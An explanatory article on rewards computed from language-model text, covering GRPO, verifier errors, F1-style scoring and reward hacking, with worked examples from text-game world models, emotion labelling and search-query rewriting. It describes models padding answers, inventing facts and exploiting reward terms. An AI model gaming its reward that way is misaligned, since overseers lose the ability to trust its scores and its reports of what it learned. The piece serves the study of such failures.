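# Rewards computed from a language model's text when the goal is the state behind it

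## What does it mean to reward the text instead of the state?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and changing the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to continue text, to steer their answers towards a specific goal, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or an explanation that gives the real reason for a decision. Usually nobody can compute the thing the designer cares about, so a program or a second model picks items out of the text (a final answer, a list of facts, a set of claims) and a formula scores those items.

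The *intended reward*, or true reward, is the score an output would get if someone could measure the designer's goal exactly. The *proxy reward* is the score the training program computes and uses instead. The proxy depends on the output's *surface form*, meaning its wording, format, length and listed items, while the goal concerns an *intended state*, such as a fact about the world or the validity of a reason. Even rewards that look exact are proxies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards for maths usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misparse the answer, and that rewards for code rely on unit tests that are never complete.

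### How a reward changes a language model

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. A model viewed this way is called a *policy*, and training shifts its probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An earlier method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each output's reward with the average for several outputs from the same prompt. One round of training runs as follows.

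1. The policy samples a group of outputs for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. The *verifier*, which is the whole procedure that turns an output into a reward, scores each one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the *group-relative advantage*.
4. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less so. Many versions add a penalty for drifting far from a reference model.

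The next round samples from the changed policy. For output $i$ in a group of $G$ outputs, let $r_i$ be its reward, $m$ the average reward of the group and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

If four outputs have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first output has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. If all four score 1, or all four score 0, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the policy does not change. Implementations set a minimum for the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero, but the advantages are still zero.

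Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt scales with the standard deviation of its rewards. With four outputs, the standard deviation is 0.5 if two are right, 0.43 if one or three are right, and zero if all four get the same reward. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ outputs in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 66% for $p = 0.9$ and $G = 4$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to one model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems and calculated that rewards would be identical in 59% of groups of four and 44% of groups of eight. Real runs vary a good deal. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, reports identical rewards in 15.75% of 20,832 groups. Yu and colleagues, in *DAPO* (2025), discard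 such groups and sample replacements.

Outputs that differ in content or quality can receive the same reward. If a verifier gives a true description and a false one the same score, the update does not favour the true one. In the basic version from *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output also receives the same advantage, so a false sentence inside a high-scoring answer gains probability along with the rest.

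### From an output to a single number

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes how maths answers are usually checked. A program extracts the final answer, normalises it, and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference. Rewards for longer texts follow the same pattern with more items, and every step discards some information.

The *extractor* is the rule, parser or model that turns an output into items. It discards everything else, which for a maths answer includes all the reasoning and often a hedge such as "probably".

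A comparison then marks each item as matching the reference or not. A near miss and a wild guess both count as a miss, and a true fact missing from the reference list gets no reward. The comparison can also fail on notation, since "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. *DAPO* avoided much of this trouble by having a language model rewrite maths problems so that each answer became an integer. Where the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the new problem is $a+b+c$. This makes the answer easy to parse but loses a little information, because a wrong triple can have the right sum.

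Aggregation reduces the matches to one number. A score of three facts out of five does not show which three matched, so a description that omits a gas leak can score the same as one that omits a rug. The group-relative step also removes the absolute level of the rewards. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 produce the same advantages as 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, so training makes the best output of a bad group more probable however bad that output is.

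*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) treats the whole chain as lossy compression, which gives different behaviours the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive equal rewards.

In an invented example of these losses, a model explores a simulated house, keeps notes on each room, and then describes the front door to a user. The door is locked. The extractor is a keyword rule that credits the fact "door locked" whenever a sentence contains both words. Four runs on the same prompt produce the sentences below. The last three columns give each run's advantage when the reward is the keyword rule, a perfect check of the sentence, or a perfect check of both the sentence and the notes.

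| Run | Sentence | Model's notes | Keyword rule | True sentence | True sentence and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The front door is locked." | locked | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1 |
| B | "The front door will not open without its key." | locked | −1.73 | +0.58 | +1 |
| C | "The front door is no longer locked." | unlocked | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1 |
| D | "The front door is locked." | unlocked | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1 |

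The verifier rejects a correct output in Run B (a *false negative*) and rewards a wrong one in Run C (a *false positive*). As a result, the keyword rule makes the true paraphrase less probable and the false sentence more probable. An extractor that handles paraphrase and negation would fix both errors.

A better extractor would do nothing about run D. The sentence is true, but the door is unlocked in the model's notes, and if the model plans its next move from those notes, it will walk into a locked door. Runs A and D contain the same words, so any reward computed from the sentence alone must be the same for both. That reward is correct if the designer wanted a true sentence, but run D is a false positive if the designer wanted a model that keeps an accurate record of the room. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about maths, that once the intended reward includes valid reasoning, a correct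 answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive.

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rewards, and its false negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, which matters early in training, when most outputs may be wrong. If 20 outputs in 100 are right and both rates are 10%, the verifier rewards 18 right outputs and 8 wrong ones, so almost a third of the outputs it rewards are wrong.

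Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the loop. The reference may be wrong or incomplete, for example if the list of facts still records the door as locked after someone has opened it. The extractor or its settings may fail. The checker, which is the test suite or judging model that makes the comparison, may also fail. Finally, the policy may have access that lets it alter the verifier or its surroundings, for instance by editing the list.

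### Coverage, precision and F1

Rewards that score a set of items often use three quantities. *Coverage*, which many papers call recall, is the share of required items that the extractor finds in the output. *Precision* is the share of extracted items that are correct. *F1* combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is coverage, and is high only when both are high.

Suppose the reference for a room lists five facts. The extractor finds four items in a description, and three of them are on the list. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.60, precision is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. A second description lists twelve items, including all five facts. Its coverage is 1.00, its precision is 5/12 = 0.42, and its F1 is 0.59. A reward for coverage alone is higher for the second description, while F1 is higher for the first.

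All of these numbers are computed from the items the extractor finds. If the first description mentions the locked door in the wording of run B, and the keyword rule misses it, the extractor finds only three items, two of them correct. Coverage then drops to 0.40, precision to 0.67 and F1 to 0.50, even though the description still mentions the door and the room has not changed.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) applies these measures to explanations of automated allow-or-block decisions. An extractor lists the features an explanation cites, such as the user's role or the target domain. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one genuine reason for the decision. Because a decision can have several sufficient reasons, recall measures how fully the explanation covers the one it covers best. The reward is the F1 score of precision and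 recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

### Entailment, neutrality and contradiction

Matching against a list breaks down when the same fact has many wordings, so some rewards rely on a classifier that judges how two texts relate. The standard categories are entailment, neutrality and contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of 570,152 labelled sentence pairs for training such classifiers. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photographs and wrote new sentences to go with them. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples:

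- *Entailment*, a sentence that is definitely true given the caption: "There are animals outdoors."
- *Neutrality*, a sentence that might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- *Contradiction*, a sentence that is definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The workers never saw the photographs. Entailment is a relation between two texts, and it guarantees that the second is true only if the first is true. If a reference document describes the front door as locked and someone has since unlocked it, "the door is locked" still follows from the document but is false.

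The labels also depend on an assumption about what the sentences refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if both describe one sinking, and are neutral if there were two boats. Bowman and colleagues reduced but did not remove this problem by tying each pair to a single scene. They collected five labels each for about a tenth of the pairs. At least three labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. Agreement was weakest for neutral pairs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to penalise unsupported statements, since "neutral" means something close to "unsupported".

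An *entailment penalty* turns such judgements into a reward by lowering the score when the classifier finds that a statement is unsupported by another text, contradicts it, or repeats what that text implies.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises over the course of training while the intended reward falls or stays flat. Verifier errors alone are not reward hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition, in which the true objective must fall, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives a formal account of which proxies allow it. The model does not need to intend to cheat. Sampling, scoring and reweighting are enough to cause reward hacking if some outputs are scored too high and the policy produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

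Economists know this idea as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists it among the sources of reward hacking: a designer picks an objective that seems to correlate well with the task, but the correlation breaks down under strong optimisation.

The keyword rule for the locked door could fail in this way. Before training, the model might write "locked" mostly about doors that are locked, so the rule would be a fair, if crude, test of accuracy. Each update makes paraphrases like run B rarer and sentences with the keyword more common, whether they are true or not. Eventually every output contains the keyword and gets a reward of 1. The advantages are then all zero, so training stops correcting anything and the false sentences stay as frequent as they have become. Something similar can happen in practice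 without a keyword rule. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct decision and ignored the reasons, 137 of 150 training steps carried no signal. The log of such a run shows a reward at or near its maximum, and unless someone can also compute the intended reward, it looks the same as the log of a model that has learned the task.

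## How is a reward built from extracted facts?

Text adventure games suit the study of such rewards because the game program keeps a complete record of its world while the player sees only short descriptions of it. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write their beliefs about a game as a list of facts, and then to predict the game's next message from that list. The reward is computed entirely from text, but the researchers could compare the lists with the game's record afterwards.

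A *world model* is a system that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Gao and colleagues used TextWorld, which generates cooking games in houses of 1 to 12 rooms, and ScienceWorld, which sets simulated science tasks. They trained the models on recordings of 2,287 TextWorld games and 540 ScienceWorld games, and kept another 439 and 60 for testing.

### Prediction through a written state

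A prediction takes three calls to the same language model.

1. *Encoding.* The model reads the history of messages and actions and writes the *current state*, a list of facts such as in(apple, fridge).
2. *Transition.* The model reads the current state and the player's next action, and writes the *next state*.
3. *Decoding.* The model reads the next state and the action, and writes the *predicted observation*, which is its guess at the game's next message.

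The transition and decoding calls do not include the history, so they have no access to anything the encoder leaves out. Gao and colleagues call this rule strict mediation. It requires the model's sentence to come from its notes, which addresses the problem of run D in the locked-door example, where the sentence was true although the notes were wrong.

Training uses a version of GRPO with a branching tree. For each history, the model writes four current states, four next states from each of those, and four predicted observations from each next state, which makes 64 observations. Each observation gets a reward, each next state gets the average reward of its four observations, and each current state gets the average reward of its four next states. The method compares each output's reward only with those of outputs from the same parent, so there are 21 groups: one of current states, four of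 next states and sixteen of observations. One training step took 1.58 times as long as a step of ordinary GRPO.

### The fact extractor

A rule-based parser extracts facts from game messages, using separate rules for each environment. It follows the game's sentence templates and recovers the locations, containers, object states and effects of actions that the text states or strongly implies. For instance, from "You take the block of cheese from the workbench", the parser could produce a fact placing the cheese in the player's inventory. A few fixed rules add logical consequences, such as cooked(X) whenever the parser extracts fried(X).

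For states, the extractor only has to read the list, because the model already writes it in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In the main experiments, the prompt also restricts the model to the game's vocabulary of predicates, such as "at", "in", "open" and "north_of", so that facts from states can exactly match facts from messages. The extractor never uses the game's hidden record. Gao and colleagues suggest that a language model could extract the facts where no such templates exist, but they did not test this.

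### The reward terms

In the formulas, $S_{\text{now}}$ and $S_{\text{next}}$ are the sets of facts in the current and next states, $\hat{F}$ is the set of facts in the predicted observation, and $F$ is the set of facts in the game's actual message.

**Observation F1** compares the facts in the predicted message with those in the real one:

$$R_{\text{obs}} = \text{F1}(\hat{F}, F)$$

No other term compares the model's output with the game's reply.

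**The format check** $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if every state on a branch is valid and 0 otherwise. A state is valid if each fact has a predicate and a list of arguments, no argument exceeds a word limit (three words in TextWorld, eight in ScienceWorld), and no fact appears twice.

**The support term** measures whether the next state contains the facts that the predicted message states. It starts from each state's coverage of that message:

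$$C_{\text{now}} = \frac{|S_{\text{now}} \cap \hat{F}|}{|\hat{F}|}, \qquad C_{\text{next}} = \frac{|S_{\text{next}} \cap \hat{F}|}{|\hat{F}|}$$

$$R_{\text{sup}} = C_{\text{next}} + (C_{\text{next}} - C_{\text{now}})$$

The part in brackets rewards the next state for covering more of the message than the current state did. The term ranges from −1 to 2. It does not penalize extra facts in the state, so that the model can remember things the next message does not mention.

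**The deduplication term** turns each fact into a short sentence and gives every pair of sentences to an entailment classifier. A pair counts as redundant if the score for either entailment or contradiction exceeds 0.5:

$$R_{\text{dedup}} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{dup}}}{N_{\text{pairs}}}$$

The program computes this for the current and next states and averages the two. The classifier also makes mistakes. Hugging Face's *Model Card for DeBERTa-v3-base-tasksource-nli* lists an accuracy of 0.89 on one entailment test and 0.52 on a harder one.

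**The ablation term** tests whether each fact in the next state is needed. The program removes one fact, decodes a new message from the rest, and marks the fact as necessary if F1 drops by more than 0.05:

$$R_{\text{abl}} = \frac{N_{\text{necessary}}}{N_{\text{facts}}}$$

A fact about a distant room may be useless for the next message but essential ten moves later, so Gao and colleagues add this term only late in training.

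The terms combine as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.5\,R_{\text{obs}} & \text{if } R_{\text{fmt}} = 0 \\ R_{\text{obs}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{dedup}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{abl}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{sup}} & \text{if } R_{\text{fmt}} = 1 \end{cases}$$

### Where the terms could mislead

The calculations in this part apply the published formulas to invented states. They do not come from Gao and colleagues.

Suppose the player is in a kitchen and opens the fridge. The game responds with a description containing four facts: the player is in the kitchen, the fridge is in the kitchen, the knife is on the counter, and the fridge is open. The current state lists the first three, and the next state lists all four. The table compares a complete prediction with one that contains only the last fact. It omits the ablation term, which is the same for both because it depends on the next state.

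| Term | Complete prediction | One fact only |
|---|---|---|
| Observation F1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Support | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Deduplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total, with weights of 0.1 | 1.225 | 0.70 |

The one-fact prediction scores 0.75 higher on support than the complete prediction because its only fact is new, but 0.6 lower on observation F1. It therefore earns a higher total reward only if the support weight exceeds 0.8. That threshold drops to 0.6 if the complete prediction comes from a current state that already lists all four of its facts, for a support of 1.0, and the short prediction comes from another that lacks its single fact, for a support of 2.0. The support gain is then 1.0 for the same loss in F1. The published weight of 0.1 is well below both thresholds.

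The support term can still change close decisions about whether to state a fact. Suppose the model has stated three of the four facts correctly, including the new one, and is unsure about a fourth that both states list. If the reward is observation F1 alone, stating the fourth fact raises the expected reward when its chance of being right is above 43%. The support term raises that threshold to 46%, which makes predictions very slightly shorter.

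Because support compares the state with the model's own prediction, an invented fact counts as supported if it appears in both. Suppose the player looks around a room, nothing changes, and both states already list the four facts in the prediction. Adding a fifth, false fact to the next state and the prediction raises support from 1.0 to 1.2, which adds 0.02 to the reward. If the other four facts were right, observation F1 falls by 0.11. If only one was right, it falls by 0.028, still more than the gain. The invented fact increases the reward only when all four were wrong, so this weakness matters most for a model that is predicting badly.

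Leaving a fact out of the current state can raise the reward without any loss of accuracy. If most kitchens in the games have a fridge, the encoder can omit the fridge and the transition call can add it back. In the unchanged room, support then rises from 1.0 to 1.25 while observation F1 stays at 1.0, which raises the reward by 0.025. When a kitchen has no fridge, the same guess lowers the reward by about 0.09. The omission therefore raises the reward on average if roughly four in five kitchens have a fridge, even though it makes the current state a worse record of the room.

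The deduplication term has a different flaw. It divides by the number of pairs of facts, so adding unrelated facts can raise the score. A state of five facts has ten pairs, and one redundant pair gives a score of 0.90. If the model adds five unrelated facts, there are 45 pairs and the score rises to 0.98, although the redundant pair is still there. Other coverage rewards also encourage this kind of padding. Deleting one of the two redundant facts would raise the score slightly more, to 1.00, but the model may learn to pad first.

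Only the ablation term directly penalizes the extra facts. If three of the original five facts are necessary, padding lowers that term from 0.6 to 0.3 and reduces the reward by 0.03, about four times what padding adds through deduplication. Until the ablation term switches on, extra facts lower the reward only if they confuse the decoder.

The ablation term also stops working when messages are long. If a correct prediction contains $n$ facts and loses one, F1 drops by $1/(2n-1)$, which exceeds 0.05 for up to ten facts but not for eleven or more. The hardest ScienceWorld messages need at least 30 facts, so losing one lowers F1 by at most about 0.017. In these messages, a fact in the state would have to support several facts in the message to count as necessary. The test also marks both facts in a redundant pair as unnecessary, because removing either one changes nothing while the other remains.

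Two terms can also conflict. When the game prints "You fried the red onion", the extractor finds both "fried" and "cooked". If the program does not apply the same rule to the state, the model must list both facts for full coverage. But "the onion is fried" entails "the onion is cooked", so the pair is likely to count as redundant. In a state of five facts, listing both adds 0.1 for support and subtracts 0.005 for deduplication.

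The format penalty only partly achieves its purpose, which is to stop the model from writing well-formed states with nothing useful in them. A valid branch whose predicted message is entirely wrong can still get 0.1 for deduplication and 0.1 to 0.2 for support. An invalid branch with an observation F1 of 0.3 gets 0.15, so the valid branch scores higher despite having nothing useful in it.

The small weights protect observation accuracy where the two conflict, but they give little protection when observation scores are tied. If the rewards of four outputs differ only by the 0.008 that one gains from padding, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the padded output an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it alone had been right. Exact ties will be uncommon among current states, whose rewards average over 16 observations, but the same scaling applies to near ties.

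### What each term did in training

Gao and colleagues added the terms one at a time, using a 4-billion-parameter model on TextWorld. The table gives observation F1 for predictions one, five and nine steps ahead, with standard errors of about 0.03. The compression ratio is the number of words in the history divided by the number in the state, so a higher ratio means a shorter state.

| Reward | 1 step | 5 steps | 9 steps | Compression ratio |
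|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation F1 only | 0.733 | 0.494 | 0.408 | not reported |
| + format check | 0.685 | 0.468 | 0.345 | 47.8 |
| + support | 0.730 | 0.597 | 0.541 | 24.3 |
| + deduplication | 0.729 | 0.607 | 0.562 | 46.2 |
| + ablation | 0.729 | 0.608 | 0.570 | 58.2 |

With observation F1 as the only reward, the model produced mostly invalid states. Adding a format check fixed that but lowered accuracy. The support term then raised accuracy above its earlier level at five and nine steps. The gain at nine steps, from 0.345 to 0.541, is several times the standard error. The later gains from deduplication and ablation are within the standard error.

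The support term roughly doubled the length of the states, as one would expect from a term that rewards coverage and doesn't penalize surplus facts. The compression ratios correspond to a state of about 21 words for a 1,000-word history before the term was added, and 41 words after. Deduplication reduced this to about 22 words, and ablation to 17. Some of the added text was probably useful, since long-range accuracy rose with it. But deduplication removed almost half of the words with no loss of accuracy, so much of the text was unnecessary for prediction.

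The table also suggests that the model did not respond to the deduplication term mainly by adding unrelated facts to dilute redundant pairs. That padding would have made the states grow when the term was added, but they shrank. Padding on a smaller scale is still possible. There is no reported comparison with the hidden state for these runs, so it is unclear whether any term made the states more accurate as well as more useful to the decoder.

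### Comparing the states with the game's record

For evaluation, Gao and colleagues computed a *state F1*, which compares the model's list of facts with the minimal set of facts behind each message. To find that set, they modified each game engine to log its full state and followed the engine's own rules for writing messages. They kept these facts out of the training data and the rewards.

The main comparison is between a strict model and a *leaky* one, which also writes a state but can read the history while it predicts. The table below gives each score for the leaky model first, then the strict one. Its second column gives the minimum number of facts behind the messages in the test.

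| Environment and model size | Facts | Observation F1, leaky / strict | State F1, leaky / strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5 billion | 4 | 0.402 / 0.397 | 0.170 / 0.221 |
| TextWorld, 4 billion | 4 | 0.633 / 0.614 | 0.271 / 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 4 | 0.693 / 0.706 | 0.425 / 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 10 | 0.784 / 0.795 | 0.610 / 0.670 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 30 | 0.356 / 0.728 | 0.365 / 0.574 |

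In the first four rows, the two models predict messages about equally well, but the strict model has the better state. With 4 billion parameters on TextWorld, the leaky model predicts slightly better from a worse state, so choosing by observation F1 alone would select the wrong model.

The paper's headline figure, a 57% gain in state quality, comes from the last row. That row is weaker evidence for this point because the strict model also predicted messages twice as well. The leaky model did worse there than a model with no written state, which scored 0.562, so something other than neglect of the state must have gone wrong.

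A leaky model can write a useless state without lowering its observation reward. Gao and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which the encoder writes the same fixed string for every history, and the decoder ignores that string and predicts from the history. Such a model can predict perfectly even though its state contains no information. It produces the same message as it would with an informative state, so it earns the same observation F1.

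Under strict mediation, the fixed string would make every prediction independent of the history, which would reduce accuracy. The paper's first proposition is that a strict model with perfect predictions must have a state that preserves everything the history reveals about the next message. This is true if the encoder always writes the same state for the same history, as it does in the evaluation, but it fails if the encoder chooses at random. Suppose a door is locked with probability 50% after one history and 90% after another. An encoder could write "locked" with those frequencies, and a decoder could repeat whatever it reads. The predictions would have the right probabilities for both histories, but the state "locked" would not show which history came before it.

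A later result in the paper avoids this problem by measuring the error separately for each state that the encoder writes:

$$I(o_{t+1}; h_t \mid \hat{s}_t, a_t) \leq \epsilon$$

The left side is the information about the next message $o_{t+1}$ that is in the history $h_t$ but not in the current state $\hat{s}_t$, given the action $a_t$. The right side is the average prediction error, measured by the KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. So if predictions from the state are good, the state must be missing little of that information.

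A state that preserves enough information may still contain false statements. The encoder and decoder are the same model, so they could come to use a false fact as a signal for a true one, or carry false facts that the decoder ignores. The paper's example of a successful state contains such an error. The player has walked from a bathroom into a corridor and looks around. The leaky model's state places the player in the bathroom, and the model predicts a description of the bathroom. The strict model's state places the player in the corridor, and the model predicts a description of the corridor, but the state also contains the fact fried(cookbook). No term in the reward checks that fact against the game. If the decoder never mentions the cookbook, the false fact reduces the reward from the ablation term only slightly, if at all.

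State F1 is an imperfect measure too. It compares the state only with the facts behind one message, so a correct memory of another room lowers precision. Such memories may explain part of the gap between 0.706 for messages and 0.531 for states. Scores are lower for predictions further ahead. At nine steps on TextWorld, the 4-billion-parameter strict model scores 0.570 for messages and 0.210 for states, and the leaky model scores 0.433 and 0.106.

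Gao and colleagues report no case in which training exploited a term of the reward. They argue that the compactness terms did not reduce the states to what was immediately visible, since long-range predictions improved. They also state several limits. They measured the quality of states but did not test whether better states help an agent plan or finish tasks. Both environments are synthetic. The encoder summarises the whole history in one attempt, and later calls cannot recover what it misses. The support, deduplication and ablation terms depend on structured fact extraction, so less orderly domains would need a learned similarity measure or a judging model.

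### Other rewards for a written state

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping group, drops all three of those terms. Its reward scores only the format and the predicted observations, including those decoded from intermediate states. Another term rewards predictions that beat a fixed baseline that the same model produced earlier from the raw history. In a simulated company, average accuracy on a 100-point scale rose from 84.9 to 86.6 with the baseline term and to 87.4 with the intermediate observations.

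This design removes the incentive to pad or omit facts to raise a score on the state itself. It also relies almost entirely on the observation reward to keep the state true, and one of the paper's experiments suggests that this pressure can be weak. Wang and colleagues inserted a fabricated loss of $5,000 a week into the state, which lowered accuracy by 5.4 points before reinforcement learning but by only 1.7 points in the final model. The final model is more robust to a false entry, but this also means that a false entry reduces the reward only slightly.

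Other projects use a judging model to score the state more directly. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), the judge lists the facts in each new observation and counts how many the updated belief captures. It also counts *stale* beliefs, which the observation contradicts but the model has left unchanged. The score is coverage multiplied by one minus the stale share of all claims. This penalises outdated facts, which the support term does not, but as with the deduplication formula, adding more claims dilutes the penalty. One stale claim among five gives a factor of 0.80, and adding five unrelated claims raises it to 0.90.

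*ABBEL* (2025) discourages long states by penalizing the longest belief in each run if it exceeds 400 tokens. The penalty applies only to runs that produce a valid belief, so that the model cannot gain by writing an empty one.

A baseline in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) comes closest to the intended state. Its judge checks the model's claims against a text description of the environment's true hidden state, which the policy never sees. A claim such as fried(cookbook) could then lose reward even if no message mentioned it. The method requires an environment that can supply the hidden state during training, and the judge still has to read the claims correctly.

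## What does a model learn when the reward counts what is covered?

When a reward measures only coverage, adding an item to an output can raise the reward but never lower it. Suppose a description must contain four facts. One output lists four items and gets three right, for a coverage of 0.75. Another lists twelve items, including all four facts, for a coverage of 1.00, even though the other eight are wrong. F1 is higher for the shorter list, at 0.75 compared with 0.50.

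When the reward counts only coverage, adding a guess raises the expected reward even if the guess has just a 1% chance of being right. Group-relative training therefore tends to make longer lists more probable until every output covers all four facts. After that, nothing in the reward favors shorter lists. The support term in the text-game experiments had the same weakness and roughly doubled the length of the states.

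F1 discourages only the less likely guesses. If a list has $c$ correct items out of $n$, and the reference has $m$, then F1 is $2c/(n+m)$. Adding an item that has a probability $q$ of being correct changes the expected value to

$$\frac{2(c+q)}{n+m+1}$$

Adding a guess raises the expected F1 whenever $q$, its chance of being right, is more than half the current F1. For the four-item list above, with an F1 of 0.75, that chance must be above 37.5%. If F1 is 0.20, it only has to be above 10%. F1 therefore gives the least protection against padding on tasks the model does badly.

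### Word overlap and required concepts

Researchers used coverage-like rewards well before the current methods. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library that can use almost any text metric as a reward. For summaries of news articles, the metrics included ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. For CommonGen, a task where the model must write a coherent sentence using given concepts, they included the share of those concepts that appear in the sentence.

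A bare list of the concepts would get full coverage without being a sentence. To discourage such tricks, Ramamurthy and colleagues evaluated each task with a mix of metrics, including at least one meant to measure naturalness. During training they also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the initial model. When the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, removing that penalty made high rewards easy to reach, but the text became less natural.

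They trained models with and without a warm start, which is a round of supervised training on human-written examples before reinforcement learning. Combining supervised training with reinforcement learning worked best. A model with 220 million parameters that had both outperformed one with 3 billion that had only supervised training. A warm start also changes the effect of the drift penalty, which measures distance from the model at the start of reinforcement learning. After a warm start, the penalty keeps the policy close to the style of the human examples. The reward itself stays the same, so fluent padding can still increase it.

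### Long lists of emotion words

A reward with a precision term can still encourage padding if the extractor merges items. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and name the emotions of the person in it, with no fixed list of labels to choose from. They first trained it on about 31,000 clips with descriptions and emotion labels, then applied GRPO with 1,000 hand-labelled clips.

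So that "happy" and "joyful" count as the same answer, the extractor reduces each word to a base form, merges synonyms, and maps the result to a broad category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups specific emotions under general ones. The reward is the F1 score of these categories, averaged over five wheels.

The trained model wrote long answers full of redundant emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms do not affect the score, while each additional word is another chance to match a label. The effect on the threshold for guessing is easy to calculate. If a share $a$ of additional words would fall into categories already on the list, a guess pays when

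$$q > (1-a)\,\frac{F_1}{2}$$

At an F1 of 0.68, close to the model's average in testing, the threshold is 34% if every word counts separately. If 60% of additional words carry no penalty, the threshold drops to 14%.

To shorten the answers, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that depends on $n$, the number of emotion words in the answer, and $m$, the number of labels. The factor is 1 if $n$ is at most $m$. They tried three versions of the factor for longer answers.

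| Penalty | Factor if $n > m$ | Factor for 12 words and 4 labels | Test score | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 | – |
| $P_1$ | $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.11 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |
| $P_2$ | $m/n$ | 0.33 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| $P_3$ | $\log m/\log n$ | 0.56 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |

All three versions stopped the overlong answers, although Lian and colleagues advise against $P_1$ because it degraded the reward. Choosing a model by test score alone would have meant picking the one without a penalty, which pads its answers. The test uses the same metric as the reward and ignores synonyms in the same way. However, padding explains little of the overall improvement, because the model scored 62.52 without reinforcement learning and the version with $P_3$ kept about 5.5 of the 5.9 points gained.

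These penalties depend only on the number of words, so a true emotion that the annotators missed lowers the reward as much as a redundant one. $P_3$ is meant to be the mildest, but for clips with a single label, the published formula gives no reward to any answer of two or more words, because $\log 1 = 0$. $P_1$ and $P_2$ would halve the reward for a two-word answer. Some excess words remained after training with a penalty. Scores fell slightly on most tests that only require classifying a clip as positive or negative, in one case from 81.30 to 79.39. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model listing nuanced emotions where one simple label would do.

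### Search queries that name several intents

Padding can also arise when the reward contains no list of required items. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a model that rewrites searches on a short-video platform. When someone searches just after watching a video, the model writes a new query that takes the video into account. The platform's own relevance model then scores how well the rewrite matches three sets of videos: those that users tend to click, those that they tend to ignore, and a random sample. With $S$ for the average relevance to each set, the original reward was

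$$r = \frac{S_{\text{click}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{ignore}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{click}}}{S_{\text{random}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

The relevance model slightly favours texts that share words with the query. During a pilot, the rewriter began adding clauses that named several things the user might have meant. In an invented example, "jaguar" becomes "jaguar hunting, or jaguar car review, or jaguar running speed". Clicked videos typically covered more intents than ignored ones, so the extra clauses raised $S_{\text{click}}$ and left $S_{\text{ignore}}$ almost unchanged.

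A length limit made the problem harder to see. The platform cuts each rewrite off after 30 tokens, and the relevance model scored only the part before the cut, so a rewrite that would have run much longer got the same reward as one that ended there. The metrics based on the reward were still improving when the monitoring system flagged that the average length was rising slowly and the share of rewrites that hit the limit was rising sharply.

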